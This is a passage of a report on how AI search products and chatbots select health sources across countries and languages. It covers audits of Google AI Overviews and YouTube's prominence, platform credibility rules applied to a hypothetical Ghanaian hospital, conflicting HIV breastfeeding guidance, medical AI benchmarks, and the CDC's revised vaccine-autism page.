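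The American figure is not comparable with the others because few American sites use a country code. Zha and Chang instead counted .gov and .edu addresses and four named institutions, including Mayo Clinic, as local. This leaves out commercial American publishers such as WebMD, whereas any commercial site with a .au address counts as local in Australia.

Zha and Chang describe a 3.5- to 13.5-fold increase when the language of the search changed. South Korea had the largest multiple, mainly because its figure for English searches was so low, but Japan gained more in percentage points (41, compared with 34 for South Korea).

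The researchers say they used each country's native or official language, but their methods section lists translations only into Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They presumably searched in Chinese in both Singapore and Malaysia, although Malaysia's national language is Malay.

Both audits tested Japanese, and together they suggest that the language of a question can matter more than the asker's location. In Nguyen and colleagues' audit, 77.3 percent of the Japanese citations were on Japanese domains, even though the annotators were in the United States. Zha and Chang found 57.5 percent for searches from Japan itself, but the audits used different products and questions, so the gap between the two figures means little.

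Zha and Chang suggest that searching in a country's official language could help people reach local information. That advice is useful in Japan, but the official language of Nigeria and Ghana is English. Zha and Chang also tested no African language, and their results can't be used to predict whether a search in Hausa would bring up more Nigerian sources, because Chinese, Japanese and Korean have far more medical text online than Hausa does.

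The paper also reports more local citations in answers about HIV, diabetes and depression than in answers about cancer. But according to its methods, the figure it compares combines local sources with major American and international institutions, so a page from the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would raise it even when the search came from Nigeria. The finding instead suggests that answers about HIV, diabetes and depression cite recognised institutions more often.

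### YouTube as a health source

In the United States, Google's AI Overviews cited YouTube more than any other site, ahead of Mayo Clinic, the CDC and the World Health Organization. YouTube also came first in many of the other countries. Alphabet owns both Google and YouTube, and Zha and Chang suggest that the AI Overviews may favour Alphabet's own property.

YouTube was also the most cited source in a larger dataset from Germany. Deda (2026), in *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*, analysed 50,807 German-language health searches from Berlin for SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing tools. YouTube received 4.43 percent of the 465,823 citations in AI Overviews but ranked 11th among ordinary search results. That comparison leaves out the video boxes on Google's results pages, so it understates how visible YouTube was in ordinary search.

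Google's AI seems to favor YouTube more than other AI products do. In Nguyen and colleagues' English results, YouTube supplied 7.7 percent of the AI Overview citations, while all social media and video sites together supplied 1.5 percent of ChatGPT's and 1.0 percent of Perplexity's. Outside health, Goodwin (2026) reports in *Google AI cites social media 52% more, ChatGPT 44% less* that YouTube still led AI Overview citations in November, while Reddit dominated ChatGPT's. ChatGPT evidently relies on different sources for mental health questions.

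YouTube hosts videos from many publishers, so its rank doesn't indicate the quality of the videos. Hospitals and health systems ran most of the channels that Zha and Chang found cited most often, led by Mass General Brigham in Boston with 53 citations. The Infographics Show, a general-interest channel with no medical credentials, had 20. In the German data, 24 of the 25 most-cited videos came from medical channels, and 21 carried a note that a licensed or trusted source had made them. Those 25 account for less than one percent of the YouTube links, though, and the rest could be much worse.

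Counting domains probably makes Canada's and India's local shares somewhat too low, because every YouTube video has the same .com domain. The channel list includes a Toronto hospital group, a health network in eastern Canada and a channel called MedSurge India, and each would count as non-local even when the person asking is in the same country.

Deda's most alarming figure, that German government health institutions received only 0.39 percent of citations, needs a similar correction. Germany's official health portal, gesundheitsinformation.de, was among the ten most-cited sites, and its share works out at about 1.3 percent of all citations. It must therefore have been counted in another category, probably trusted information providers, which includes sites related to government institutions. Official information is still a small share of citations, but larger than 0.39 percent.

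YouTube was cited most, but eight of the ten most-cited sites belonged to German organisations, including two health insurers and a heart charity. German speakers who search from Germany mostly see institutions from their own country, unlike people who search in English from Nigeria.

### Google and Baidu on Traditional Chinese Medicine

Baidu also cited its own sites heavily, including Baidu Health and the encyclopedia Baidu Baike, but its most-cited source was Bohe, an independent medical information platform.

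The two search engines differed most on Traditional Chinese Medicine, which the audit covered with 30 searches about herbal medicine, acupuncture and cupping. Google produced an AI Overview for roughly 90 percent of searches about common conditions but only about 42 percent of those about Traditional Chinese Medicine. Baidu answered these searches more often than Google, but its answers averaged only about one citation each.

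Zha and Chang then used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to score Baidu's answers in China and Google's in the United States. The model estimated how supportive or sceptical of Traditional Chinese Medicine each answer was, and whether it recommended seeing a professional or included a safety warning. A reviewer fluent in English and Mandarin checked a sample of the scores. Baidu's answers were more supportive of traditional treatments than Google's, but had clearer safety warnings.

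This comparison uses few answers. If Google's 42 percent rate applied to the American searches, there were only about 13 Google answers on the subject. The company, country and language also all differed, so any of them could explain the difference in results. Zha and Chang apparently also collected Google's answers in Chinese from Singapore. Comparing those with Baidu's would at least have removed the difference in language.

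The scores don't measure whether the advice was medically sound. A supportive answer about acupuncture for chronic pain and one about herbs for cancer could get the same score, although the second could do far more harm.

### Missing pages or low ranking?

Zha and Chang offer two explanations for the low local shares. Authoritative local pages may be scarce or hard to find online, or the search system may select better-known international institutions over local pages that do exist. They acknowledge that their data can't distinguish between the two.

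Nguyen and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because citations in their audit seemed to follow the supply of material in each language. That fits the Japanese and Spanish results, but they didn't count how many suitable pages existed, so they can't rule out ranking. They also asked only three questions per language, and the wording wasn't always natural. For example, the Spanish question about suicidal thoughts is ungrammatical, and one of the Nepali questions has a spelling mistake. Either error could have affected what the search software found.

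Norway and Nigeria probably have low shares for different reasons. Norway's health authorities publish plenty of material, but mostly in Norwegian, so an English search may match other pages better. This can't be the main problem in Nigeria, where public agencies publish in English. Instead, Nigerian pages may be scarce, Google may rank them low, or Nigerian publishers may use .com and .org addresses that the audit didn't count as Nigerian.

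Some evidence suggests that AI Overviews select sources differently from ordinary search, even when suitable pages are plentiful. In Agnoli and colleagues' American sample, the overviews cited only 44.4 percent of the pages that ranked in Google's top five. They also cited commercial publishers more, and academic and government sources less, than the ordinary results did. Similar selection could exclude a Nigerian agency's page that had ranked well, but nobody has shown that this happens.

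A direct test would start with pages from Nigerian health agencies. Researchers could confirm that Google has indexed the pages and write questions that each one answers well, then ask those questions from a Nigerian location and record the AI Overview's citations and the ordinary search results. If a page ranked near the top but the overview didn't cite it, the problem would be how the overview selects its sources. If the page ranked 80th, the problem would be ordinary search ranking. If the researchers struggled to find suitable pages in the first place, there would be a real shortage of them.

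They could then repeat the test in Hausa and Yoruba.

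## How platforms, encyclopedias and AI companies decide that a source is reliable

Some local health pages may be missing from AI answers because of rules about what counts as a reliable source. Several of these rules are public, and applying them all to the same case can show how they treat institutions outside rich countries.

This section applies real rules to an imaginary example, a government-run district hospital in northern Ghana that publishes in Dagbani, a language of the region. A doctor and two nurses there make short videos about malaria, severe bleeding and danger signs in pregnancy. They post the videos on YouTube and matching leaflets on a small website. Their advice follows Ghana's national guidelines.

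### Principles written for American organisations

YouTube's rules for health channels go back to *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media* (Kington, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021), a paper that YouTube helped to fund. Its six authors worked as an advisory group for the National Academy of Medicine in the United States, and YouTube gave the academy $100,000 towards the running costs. The authors were not paid, and YouTube's representatives attended only the first hour of the first meeting. The paper gives the authors' own views, not an official position of the academy.

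They set out three principles for credible sources. A source should be science-based, meaning its information fits the best evidence available at the time. It should be objective, which requires steps to limit the influence of money and other interests. It should also be transparent and accountable by disclosing its conflicts of interest, its mistakes and the limits of what it knows.

Under these principles the group listed 19 attributes. A credible source should have most of them, but there is no pass mark, because some matter more than others. Here is how the Ghanaian hospital might do on eight of them.

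| Attribute | The hospital in northern Ghana |
|---|---|
| Dates its information and tries to update it | Easy to meet |
| Cites evidence | Possible, though most of the citations would lead to English documents |
| Has someone review material before publication | Possible if a second clinician reads Dagbani |
| Uses a consensus process among experts | Only indirectly, by following national guidelines |
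| Links to other credible sources, and they link back | Half possible, since few other sites are likely to link to Dagbani leaflets |
| Keeps health information apart from political and financial messages | Easy to meet |
| Posts corrections in public | Easy to meet |
| Gives priority to accessible information | A clear strength, because it publishes in the language its patients speak |

The hospital does fairly well but is weakest on links. That test is partly circular because a source gains credibility when credible sources link to it, so an institution that few people know online starts at a disadvantage.

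Checking every organisation like this would take a long time, so Kington and colleagues suggested that platforms begin by presuming a source is credible if it belongs to a category that somebody already oversees, such as accredited hospitals, government agencies and medical journals in a recognised index. They called accreditation an "imperfect proxy", since an accreditor checks how well a hospital treats patients, not whether its videos are reliable.

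A public hospital in Ohio would benefit from this presumption. The Ghanaian hospital has a similar claim, but the paper covered only organisations based in the United States and said that international use would need more research and partners abroad. Of the 49 public comments on its early ideas, 44 came from the United States and only one came from an African country, Egypt.

### The World Health Organization's part

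In December 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) held an online meeting to discuss whether the principles would work elsewhere. The fifteen experts who took part agreed that the principles broadly would, according to extracts from the meeting report in HIFA's *Three publications on the credibility of health information on social media* (2022). HIFA is an international network that campaigns for reliable healthcare information.

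The experts still expected difficulties in applying the principles across countries. According to the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Ensuring the credibility of health information in social media* (2022), a British commentary on the American paper, they found "science-based" the easiest to apply, but thought "objective" and "transparent and accountable" could mean different things in different places. They also thought that culture, language and a country's politics affect which sources people find credible. As a simple extra test of transparency, they suggested checking that the source does not sell a product.

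The National Academy of Medicine then announced in *NAM & WHO Encourage Digital Platforms to Apply Global Principles* that it and the WHO were urging social media companies to adopt the principles. YouTube now describes them as "verified by the WHO", which makes the support sound firmer than it was, because a discussion among fifteen people is much weaker evidence than a trial on real health channels in several countries would be. HIFA's coordinator, Neil Pakenham-Walsh, also objected that the consultations had relied on small expert groups and poorly publicised surveys, and had left out librarians and others who work on health information.

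A second group, convened by American medical societies with the academy and the WHO, extended the principles to individuals, companies and nonprofits without accreditation (Burstin, Curry and colleagues, 2023). The group was told to think globally, but almost all of its 26 members worked for American organisations.

Burstin and colleagues added a fourth principle, "inclusive and equitable", because they worried that the other three might suppress good information from less familiar voices. They warned that a platform may unintentionally silence some sources if it sets standards those sources can never meet. They also noted that no single medical credential exists worldwide, and proposed that individuals show whatever licence, training or expertise is appropriate in their region. Under this proposal, the doctor in northern Ghana could show her Ghanaian licence.

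### Which health channels YouTube accepts

YouTube has adopted a similar shortcut, but applies it country by country. In August 2026 it listed 11 countries, none of them in Africa, where accredited hospitals, public health departments and government organisations are eligible for its health features without applying: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Brazil, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Indonesia. Individuals and other organisations can apply in all of these countries except India.

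The hospital can apply only through a feedback form, by sending YouTube its channel details, country and website with the tag "#healthinfo". YouTube reviews these requests periodically and warns that even eligible channels may take months to appear. It describes this route as one for organisations, so a Ghanaian doctor with her own channel seems to have no way to apply.

A Dagbani-speaking doctor with a British licence could apply, even if she made the same videos. She would need more than 1,500 hours of public viewing in the past year, or 1.5 million views of short videos in the past 90 days. Reaching 1,500 hours takes 30,000 complete viewings of a three-minute video, which may be hard in a language with a small online audience. A company called LegitScript would check her licence, and she would usually get a decision within a month or two.

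The rules therefore make it easier for doctors abroad to become recognised sources than for doctors in Ghana. Nigatu and colleagues point to YouTube's country list as one reason some communities may struggle to find verified health information that fits their circumstances.

Accepted channels can appear on a separate shelf in the search results, and a panel under their videos describes the source. According to YouTube, these features are not available in every country or language, so the hospital could be approved and still gain little. Another shelf, for first aid, covers bleeding and other emergencies and is available in 11 countries, again none of them in Africa.

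The main shelf can also include videos from other countries if they are in the language of the search. An English search in Ghana could therefore bring up videos from American and British hospitals. There are few such videos to add for a Dagbani search, because Dagbani speakers live mostly in Ghana.

YouTube's shelf goes further than the 2021 paper, in which Kington and colleagues took no position on whether platforms should promote credible sources. They advised against labels such as "credible" and preferred neutral descriptions such as "Accredited Health Care Organization". YouTube's panels use similar descriptions.

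YouTube's decisions might also affect AI answers, since Google's AI Overviews often cite YouTube. Most of the top-cited videos in the German data carried a note about their source, but that doesn't prove that the note helped them get cited. Good medical channels may attract both.

### What Google asks its raters to reward

About 16,000 contract workers use a manual to score Google's search results, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026). No single score changes a page's ranking, but together the scores help Google test and train its ranking systems. John Mueller of Google has cautioned that the manual is "not a guide for search ranking" (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google*, 2026). The manual is best read as describing what Google wants its software to favour.

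In the September 2025 edition, Google (2025) sets its highest standards for "Your Money or Your Life" topics, on which bad information could seriously harm society or a person's health, finances or safety. When to go to the emergency room is clearly such a topic. How often to replace a toothbrush is a borderline case, because people often discuss it with friends and slightly imperfect advice is unlikely to do much harm.

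Raters place each page on a scale from "Lowest" to "Highest". They consider its purpose, the harm it could do, the quality of its main content, and the reputation of the site and the author. They also judge how trustworthy the page is, using the author's experience, expertise and authority as evidence. Medical advice should agree with well-established expert consensus. Raters must check government and university pages for harm like any others.

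Much of this favors the hospital. One of Google's examples of a trustworthy health site has content from doctors, produced by a medical institution. Under the manual, sites that machine-translate thousands of pages at a time without checking the result also get no credit for effort. The hospital's own leaflets should therefore score better than unchecked machine translations into Dagbani, if the rater can tell the two apart.

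Reputation is harder to establish, because raters must find out what independent sources say about a site and believe them over the site's own account. The hospital may have an excellent reputation among its patients, but if they praise it only in conversation, a rater will find nothing. Finding nothing is different from finding something bad, but Mayo Clinic still has decades of press coverage in its favour, while the hospital has none.

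Google also requires raters to know the language and place they are working on and to represent "the cultural standards of your rating locale". A Dagbani speaker from Tamale, the main city of northern Ghana, would know what the hospital is and could judge whether its leaflets make sense. But if Google has no such raters, its software must judge Dagbani pages by what it has learned from ratings in other languages.

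A good ranking would not guarantee a citation either, as the American audit of AI Overviews showed.

### Wikipedia editors and chatbot companies

On Wikipedia, volunteers decide which sources to accept. Editors of the English edition keep a list of sources they have argued about repeatedly, with verdicts that range from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", which means editors should normally avoid the source. The hospital would not be on the list because nobody has argued about it. Editors would judge the leaflets case by case and would not treat the hospital's absence from the list as a rejection.

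For medical claims, English Wikipedia prefers guidelines from major expert bodies and reviews of research. A leaflet from a single hospital, whether in Ghana or Boston, would be weak support for the dose of a drug but a good source for which services the hospital offers.

Each language edition of Wikipedia judges for itself which sources are reliable. In 2017 English editors decided to stop citing the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, in most cases, but that decision does not bind other editions. A small edition that still uses a source English editors have rejected may have too few people to check its sources, or its editors may know the source better than English editors do. The Dagbani Wikipedia, for example, could reasonably cite the hospital for local information that few English editors could read.

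English Wikipedia accepts sources in other languages, but editors may still reject sources they cannot read, as the history professor with Amharic sources found.

A chatbot that searches the web depends partly on its search provider's judgement. To appear in ChatGPT's results, the hospital's website would also have to allow OpenAI's crawler. If the hospital published only videos, its work might reach users of ChatGPT but not of Anthropic's Claude, since Amani and colleagues never saw YouTube in Claude's search results.

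AI companies also pay some publishers for access to their text. In 2023 and 2024 OpenAI signed agreements with the Associated Press, Germany's Axel Springer, France's *Le Monde* and Spain's Prisa, among others. Such agreements favour publishers with large archives, which usually work in languages with large news industries. The agreements are also little evidence that a publisher's medical information is reliable, because a company may want a newspaper's archive for reasons other than its health coverage.

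### The same criteria everywhere?

The best argument for common criteria is that popularity is a poor guide to medicine. A platform that relied only on what a community watches and trusts would promote the widely watched videos recommending prayer for anxiety and claiming that fruit kills cancer. Criteria such as citing evidence and disclosing what one sells give the platform a reason to refuse such videos in any language.

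Common criteria can also protect people from their own governments. Kington and colleagues mention that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention removed scientific guidance after allegations of political pressure on its staff. If every government could decide which health sources were reliable in its country, a ministry under such pressure could declare itself reliable. Critics can hold that ministry to outside standards for corrections and conflicts of interest.

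This protection is weaker than it looks, because the shortcut treats government bodies as credible by default. It also leaves the decision with a company that has its own interests. To address this problem, Kington and colleagues suggested that platforms hand the checking to an independent organisation that no platform should fund alone.

The argument against common criteria is that they favour institutions that have money and websites and use English. An organisation needs staff to run a review process, a web presence to attract links, and press coverage so that raters can find evidence of its reputation. Oral knowledge is even less likely to meet such criteria. The bias can also affect groups in rich countries. The chair of the British academy's patient committee argued that the 2021 principles could favour professional opinion over information from patient groups and charities, which may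 draw on the experience of living with an illness.

Defenders can reply that most of the attributes cost very little, since anyone can date a leaflet, name its author and correct a mistake. Lower standards for poor countries would also give patients there less protection from errors such as wrong doses, which are just as dangerous there as in rich countries.

That reply is right about the standards, but it doesn't justify how platforms check them. The hospital could meet most of the 2021 attributes, but YouTube's automatic eligibility still excludes it because of its country. A platform could keep the same standards and accept different proof, as Burstin and colleagues propose for individuals. For example, it could accept the hospital's place in Ghana's public health service as it accepts accreditation in the United States, then pay a clinician who reads Dagbani to check a sample of the videos.

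A platform cannot reliably promote good material or remove bad material without someone who can read the language. Nigatu and Raji (2024), in *I Searched for a Religious Song in Amharic and Got Sexual Content*, found that harmless searches, including the names of famous children's programmes, brought up sexual videos that broke YouTube's rules. They also cite a 2023 company report in which 89.2 percent of YouTube's human moderators worked in English. That report covered only official languages of the European Union, so it doesn't count moderators who read Amharic. The experts at the WHO meeting had already asked platforms to moderate content in as many languages as they realistically could.

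Kington and colleagues concede that platforms may have no financial reason to do this work. Platforms have even less reason to do it for a language with few viewers. The researchers suggest that platforms use their own data to find the sources that marginalised groups already rely on, and assess those first. In northern Ghana, for example, YouTube could look up which health channels Dagbani speakers watch and have someone check them, instead of waiting for a hospital to get in touch through the feedback form.

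## Which guidance applies when health authorities disagree

Health authorities sometimes give different advice, so even a source that passes every reliability check can give a reader the wrong instruction. For example, HIV can pass from mother to baby through breast milk. Modern treatment makes this rare, but authorities disagree on how mothers with HIV should feed their babies given the remaining risk.

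### Opposite advice for the same test result

In a hypothetical case, a mother in rural South Africa is taking HIV treatment and breastfeeding her four-month-old. Her latest test shows 300 copies of the virus per millilitre of blood. Her doctors would call the virus suppressed if the count were below 50. She asks a chatbot, in Zulu, whether she should stop breastfeeding.

The US federal guidance, *Preventing HIV Transmission During Infant Feeding*, advises a mother to stop breastfeeding as soon as her virus becomes detectable and to use formula or donor milk while the clinic looks for the cause. It adds that most experts recommend stopping permanently at 200 copies or more. The South African National Department of Health's *National Consolidated Guidelines for the Prevention and Management of HIV* (2026) instead recommends that a woman on the standard first-line treatment continue to breastfeed,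 and that her baby get preventive medicine while the clinic works to suppress the virus again.

The World Health Organization's advice depends partly on the country. In recommendations released in January 2026, the WHO (2025) supports breastfeeding for at least 12 months where the national programme recommends it. It says mothers whose virus is suppressed should still be able to choose breastfeeding where the programme recommends formula.

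| Situation | US panels | WHO | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother's virus is suppressed | Explain formula, donor milk and breastfeeding, and support her choice | Breastfeed for at least 12 months, or offer the choice where national policy is formula | Give only breast milk for six months, then add food and continue for two years or longer |
| The baby is at higher risk | Use formula or donor milk if the virus is detectable | Give the baby three drugs for six weeks, then one until the virus is suppressed or breastfeeding ends | Continue breastfeeding, and give the baby one drug for six weeks and another for at least 12 |

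The WHO's definition of high risk mainly covers mothers who started treatment late, were diagnosed late or had more than 1,000 copies shortly before delivery. A rise to 300 copies four months later doesn't clearly fit it, so the South African rule is more useful to this mother.

African health ministries also differ from one another. Like South Africa, Kenya supports breastfeeding to 24 months or beyond, according to its national AIDS programme's *Integrated Guidelines for Prevention, Treatment and Management of HIV, Sexually Transmitted Infections* (NASCOP, 2026). But the Kenyan guidelines give high-risk babies three drugs for 14 weeks, then one drug until six weeks after breastfeeding ends. A chatbot that treated African guidance as uniform could give correct feeding advice but recommend the wrong medicine for the baby.

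### Water, money and treatment

Feeding a baby formula removes the risk of HIV from breast milk, but it brings other dangers if the family has no clean water or can't afford enough formula. In 2010 the WHO advised giving formula only where it was acceptable, feasible, affordable, sustainable and safe. Where many infants die of diarrhoea, pneumonia and undernutrition, breastfeeding offers a baby the best chance of surviving without HIV.

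The size of the HIV risk is uncertain. The US panels cite a 2025 analysis of 13 studies, which put the risk of transmission at 0.1 percent per month when the mother's latest test was below 50 copies and 0.3 percent when it was 50 or higher. With a constant monthly risk *r*, the risk over six months is

1 − (1 − *r*)⁶,

or about 0.6 percent and 1.8 percent. But the higher monthly figure has a confidence interval that runs from 0 to 1.8 percent, and the top of that range would mean a six-month risk of about 10 percent. For a family in Boston with clean water and a supply of formula, avoiding even a small chance of HIV may be worth the switch. A family that draws water from a river has to set the same chance against the danger of the formula itself.

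Access to treatment also matters. If neither mother nor baby received HIV drugs, 15 to 20 percent of breastfed babies would acquire HIV over two years. In the Kenyan news report *Breastfeeding and undetectable*, Ojiambo (2026) describes mothers' old fear of infecting their babies as largely unfounded, provided the health system works as designed. South Africa schedules a viral load test every six months during breastfeeding, whereas the US panels describe testing every one or two months as one approach. A rise in viral load could therefore go unnoticed for longer in South Africa.

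Wealth doesn't explain the whole disagreement. The WHO cites modelling studies from Canada and South Africa that found breastfeeding more cost-effective than formula. The US panels acknowledge that some Americans lack safe water or have trouble getting formula, and cite surveys in which American specialists were very averse to any remaining risk of HIV. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Infant Feeding for Persons Living With and at Risk for HIV* describes formula and donor milk as the only options certain to prevent transmission after birth, but also tells doctors to support mothers with suppressed virus who want to breastfeed. No study has directly compared breastfeeding with formula among these mothers, so the authorities have to decide how much weight to give a small, poorly measured risk.

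If the mother in South Africa follows the American answer, her baby loses the protection of breast milk and may get formula mixed with unsafe water. Neighbours who see her using formula may also guess that she has HIV. If an American mother follows the South African answer, she exposes her baby to a risk of HIV infection that she could probably have avoided safely. She may also not have the infant medicine that the South African advice depends on.

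A model answering from its training data alone might give neither version. Pollock and Levison (2023), in *2023 Updated Guidelines on Infant Feeding and HIV in the United States*, explain that American mothers with HIV heard for decades that formula was their only safe option. The advice changed in 2023, after campaigning by people with HIV and new evidence on suppressed virus. The kind of text that developers use for training still contains decades of the older advice, so a model could tell a mother with suppressed virus that she must not breastfeed, which is now wrong even in the United States.

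### Whose guidelines the tests reward

There is little direct evidence on which country's guidelines models follow by default. The earlier comparison with Wikipedia found that health answers resembled the English edition more than the local one, but it didn't compare them with guidelines. The question about 300 copies would be a better test. Researchers could ask it in English and Zulu, with and without naming South Africa, and record whether the model recommends stopping.

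It is easier to see which guidelines researchers use to grade models, and most come from rich countries:

- *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) tested Google's medical system AMIE with 527 documents from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and 100 from BMJ Best Practice, a British reference service for doctors.
- *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (2026) relied mostly on American organisations, including for HIV.
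- *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) drew on 3,418 guidelines from North America, Europe, Australia, East Asia and international organisations, but lists no African country.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), which also uses BMJ Best Practice, acknowledges that its reference answers miss some of the changes poorer countries need because their diseases, diagnostic tests and available drugs differ. A model could do well on all four tests without being able to give Kenya's guidance on protecting breastfed babies from HIV.

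OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses doctors' judgement instead. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped develop it. The conversations cover seven themes, such as emergencies and global health. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria that a good answer should meet and gave them positive or negative points. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is

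score = points for all criteria met ÷ total positive points available.

The physician who writes the criteria can therefore decide which country's advice counts as correct. Suppose that one doctor in Chicago and another in Durban write criteria for the mother's question:

| Criterion | Points in Chicago | Points in Durban |
|---|---|---|
| Advises her to stop breastfeeding now | 7 | −7 |
| Advises another viral load test | 3 | 3 |
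| Advises restarting the baby's medicine | – | 7 |

An answer that tells her to stop breastfeeding and repeat the test gets 10 out of 10 in Chicago. In Durban it gets −4 out of 10. (These criteria are invented.)

According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Mutisya and colleagues, a team of Kenyan researchers, criticised HealthBench in 2025 for relying on individual experts' judgement where stronger evidence exists, neglecting tropical diseases and assuming Western clinical conditions. They proposed basing the scores on clinical guidelines instead, using Kenyan, South African and WHO documents as examples. *GAPS* (2025) also objects that HealthBench doesn't formally link its criteria to the strength of the medical evidence.

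HealthBench's designers recruited widely, and its global health theme is meant to reward answers that suit local conditions. Mutisya and colleagues didn't test their alternative, so they have not shown how often it would change a model's score. Using guidelines would also still require choosing an authority. The Kenyan and South African documents prescribe different medicines for the same baby, so each question would have to specify a country.

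*Position* (2026), a paper on how medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, used a language model and manual checks to compare the 1,135 criteria in a later version of the benchmark, HealthBench Professional, with published guidelines. Of the 985 clinical criteria, 881 (about 89 percent) had support in a guideline, 28 contradicted the guideline, 67 didn't appear in it, and nine concerned questions on which the guideline reported a lack of evidence or consensus. This partly answers the complaint about opinion, because most of the criteria have support beyond one doctor's opinion. But a criterion that matched an American guideline could pass this check even if South Africa's health department recommended the opposite.

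African researchers have also built their own tests. Mutisya and colleagues created Alama Health QA from Kenya's clinical guidelines. It mentions malaria, HIV and tuberculosis more often than the five other medical question sets they compared it with. One of those sets was AfriMed-QA, which *KGARevion* (2024) describes as 15,275 questions from more than 500 contributors in 16 countries. In *AfriMed-QA* (2024), Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues found that models did worse on the set's multiple-choice questions than on questions from the American medical licensing exam.

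AfriMed-QA has no formal link to national guidelines, so it tests knowledge of medicine as African clinicians teach and practise it, and only indirectly tests whether a model follows a particular ministry's guidelines. Both tests are in English, so a good score on either wouldn't show that a model could explain the Kenyan rules in Swahili, let alone give reliable advice in Hausa or Twi.

### When a dominant source changes its position

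On 19 November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. The CDC had previously told readers that studies showed no link. It now described the statement that vaccines do not cause autism as "not an evidence-based claim", saying that studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. It kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and a note explaining that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee.

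The change didn't follow from new research showing a link. In December 2025 the WHO's vaccine safety committee reviewed the evidence again and reaffirmed that vaccines do not cause autism. The CDC's new wording also sets a standard that research can't meet, because a study can show that any effect would have to be very small but can't rule out every possible effect.

American and South African authorities can both give good advice about breastfeeding even when they disagree, because families in the two countries face different dangers. Whether vaccines cause autism, however, doesn't depend on a family's water supply or the price of formula. The CDC still had its official mandate after it changed the page, but it was no longer an accurate source on this question.

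The effects of the CDC's revision to its page on autism could reach well beyond the United States. Wikipedia editions in several languages often cite the CDC, and Google's AI Overviews still cited it heavily six months after the revision. Those citations don't show what the overviews told people about autism, because an answer could cite the revised page either to repeat it or to explain why other experts reject it.

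The likely effect of an edited page about vaccines and autism depends on how a system finds its answer. A model that answers without searching was probably trained on many older statements that vaccines don't cause autism, so one edited page should change its answers little at first. A system that searches the web can retrieve the new wording the same day, and it may repeat the claim if its designers treat every page on a government site as reliable. Google's manual for its quality raters offers some protection because it doesn't exempt government pages from its standards.

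Translation could spread the error further. A chatbot that finds no vaccine page in Tigrinya may translate the CDC's claim from English, and the reader would have no sign that the agency had recently changed its position.

To measure any of this, researchers would need answers from the same products before and after 19 November 2025, with search on and off. They would also have to record whether each answer repeated the CDC's claim, rejected it or described the dispute. Repeating the questions in several languages would show whether the revised page had more influence where local material is scarce.

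The United States also left the WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. Until then, a designer could often treat US health authorities and the WHO as interchangeable, and the health audit by Zha and Chang counted both as recognised institutions. They have also shared expertise. An American co-chaired the group that wrote the WHO's new HIV recommendations, and the group cited the US panels' guidance as evidence on the risk of breastfeeding. As their guidance diverges, a chatbot that cites "leading health authorities" will more often have to name the one it is citing.

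### Traditional medicine

Authorities also differ over herbal and other traditional treatments. In May 2025 the WHO's member states adopted a global traditional medicine strategy for 2025 to 2034. It aims to strengthen the evidence, regulate products and practitioners, bring safe and effective treatments into health systems, and help communities benefit from their own knowledge.

The strategy supports traditional medicine as a field without endorsing particular remedies. If someone asks in Twi whether a herbal drink cures malaria, a chatbot should base its answer on evidence about that plant, at that dose, for that disease. It shouldn't cite the strategy as evidence that the drink works, or dismiss the drink just because it is traditional. It should also tell anyone who might have malaria to get tested promptly.

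National rules also help determine which guidance applies. Ghana regulates traditional practitioners, and some of its public hospitals have herbal medicine clinics. A chatbot that relied on American pages could fail to mention a legal service at the reader's nearest hospital. But a licence only authorises someone to practise, and doesn't prove that every treatment works. Baidu's answers on Chinese medicine were more supportive than Google's and had clearer safety warnings, so it is possible to take traditional medicine seriously and still be careful about harm.

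### Ministry, WHO or both?

A chatbot's designers could tell it to follow the reader's national health ministry. The mother in South Africa would then have received the right answer, and the approach suits any advice that depends on which drugs, tests and clinics are available. Some health services already build chatbots around their own national guidelines.

The chatbot first has to identify the user's country, though, and the language of the question isn't enough to do that. The ministry's guidance may also be out of date or unavailable online. A ministry can be wrong for political reasons, as the CDC's revision shows. If a chatbot always deferred to the national authority, it would have told American parents that the question of vaccines and autism was open.

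Following the WHO avoids some of these problems, because it gives a chatbot a reasonable starting point when the country is unknown and a way to notice when a ministry has departed from the evidence. But on infant feeding, the WHO's own advice depends on what the national programme recommends. Its recommendations also take time to reach clinics. A WHO review of policies in 18 African countries with many HIV cases found wide differences in how far they had adopted its 2016 advice on medicine for babies. A chatbot that follows the WHO may therefore recommend a drug that a mother's country doesn't supply, which is of little use to her.

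The WHO lets others translate its HIV recommendations, but they must add a notice that the WHO isn't responsible for the translation and that the English edition is binding. A chatbot that follows WHO guidance when answering in Twi may therefore be giving a version that nobody at the WHO has checked.

The remaining policy is to state the disagreement. It is the most transparent of the three, and it shows people that the answer depends on which authority is chosen. But it can leave them with nothing to act on. A mother with a hungry baby can't follow two opposite instructions, and she may not know enough about viral loads to choose between them. On vaccines and autism, presenting the CDC and the WHO as two equal sides would make a well-studied question look unsettled.

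The best policy depends on why the authorities disagree. When local conditions explain the difference, as with infant feeding, the chatbot should ask which country the person lives in and follow that country's current guidance. It should mention other advice if the person is likely to come across it, for example because she has moved abroad or has a sister in the United States. When authorities disagree about a fact, the chatbot should go by the evidence and say that an official body disagrees.

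Sorting disagreements into these two kinds takes judgement, and some cases are mixed. American and South African doctors might weigh a small risk of HIV differently even if they had perfect information about a family's water and income. The chatbot can leave that difference unresolved and still tell the mother in South Africa what she needs to know: that her own health service advises her to keep breastfeeding, that her baby should restart preventive medicine, and that she should contact her clinic straight away.

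## How far answers agree across languages

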